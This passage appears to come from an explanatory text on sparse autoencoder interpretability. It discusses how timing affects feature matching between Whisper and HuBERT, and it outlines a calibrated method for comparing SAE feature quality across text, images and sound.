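Timing could account for part of the gap. Suppose a feature in each model is active for four frames on the same 80-millisecond phone. If one starts a frame later than the other, they share three of five frames, and their overlap of 0.6 counts as a match. If it starts two frames later, they share two of six and the overlap falls to 0.33, even though both could be excellent features for that phone. In AudioSAE's phone test, features with the right label were active on about 90 per cent of frames in both models, which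 suggests that the models have more in common than 180 features.

Allowing a delay of a few frames would show how much of the disagreement comes from timing. Another option is to count a match when two features are active on the same spoken sounds, regardless of the exact frames. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether vision models with different designs and training learn the same concepts, by learning a shared set of features for several models at once. A shared set of features for Whisper and HuBERT would show which ones help to reconstruct the activations of both models.

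### A fair test across modalities

A fair comparison could start with a model that accepts text, images and sound, so that the network and layer stay the same. Researchers would train a separate SAE for each modality on the model's activations, with the same dictionary size and the same share of active features. Each SAE should train on more data until the share of features that recur across seeds stops rising. Using the same number of training vectors for each would not be enough, because a million audio frames contain less variety than a million text tokens.

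The units should also match across modalities. Consecutive active frames would count as one event, and the judge would receive a whole image, a sentence or a sound clip of about two seconds. For each modality, researchers would draw 300 features at random, excluding only those that are never active, and label them using examples from across the activation range. Half of the test examples would activate the feature. The rest would include lookalikes, such as a wolf for a dog feature in images or "sh" for an "s" feature in speech. Lookalikes should be included in the test but not necessarily in labelling, because Meissen and colleagues got worse labels when they showed similar images as counterexamples at that stage.

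The judge's ability then has to be separated from the quality of the features. Meissen and colleagues took a step in this direction with faces whose attributes they knew. Even the correct labels scored only 0.88, partly because the activations they used didn't match the attributes perfectly. For a comparison across modalities, people could annotate examples for known concepts, and the judge would try to detect those concepts directly. Shuffled labels would give the lower limit:

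$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{S - S_{\text{shuffled}}}{S_{\text{known}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

Suppose shuffled labels score 0.50 in both text and sound. Text features score 0.80 and sound features score 0.65, while the judge scores 0.95 on known text concepts and 0.72 on known sounds. The calibrated scores are then 0.67 for text and 0.68 for sound, so the judge's weaker performance on sound would account for the entire 15-point raw gap. This correction is accurate only if the known concepts are about as hard to detect as the features' labels.

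The erasure test needs concepts that can be written about, photographed and recorded, such as dogs, rain, guitars and laughter. Researchers would count the features they must delete before a fixed classifier fails, then repeat the count with a classifier retrained after every deletion. To test stability, they would train at least five SAEs per modality and report both the overlap of events and the similarity of directions. They would apply the random controls described for neurons to each modality.

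If sound features still had lower calibrated scores, the next step would be to check which ones failed. Failures mostly among features for pitch, timbre and room acoustics would suggest a shortage of words for sounds. Failures among features for dogs and guitars, which the judge can recognise and name, would be much stronger evidence that the features themselves mix several meanings.
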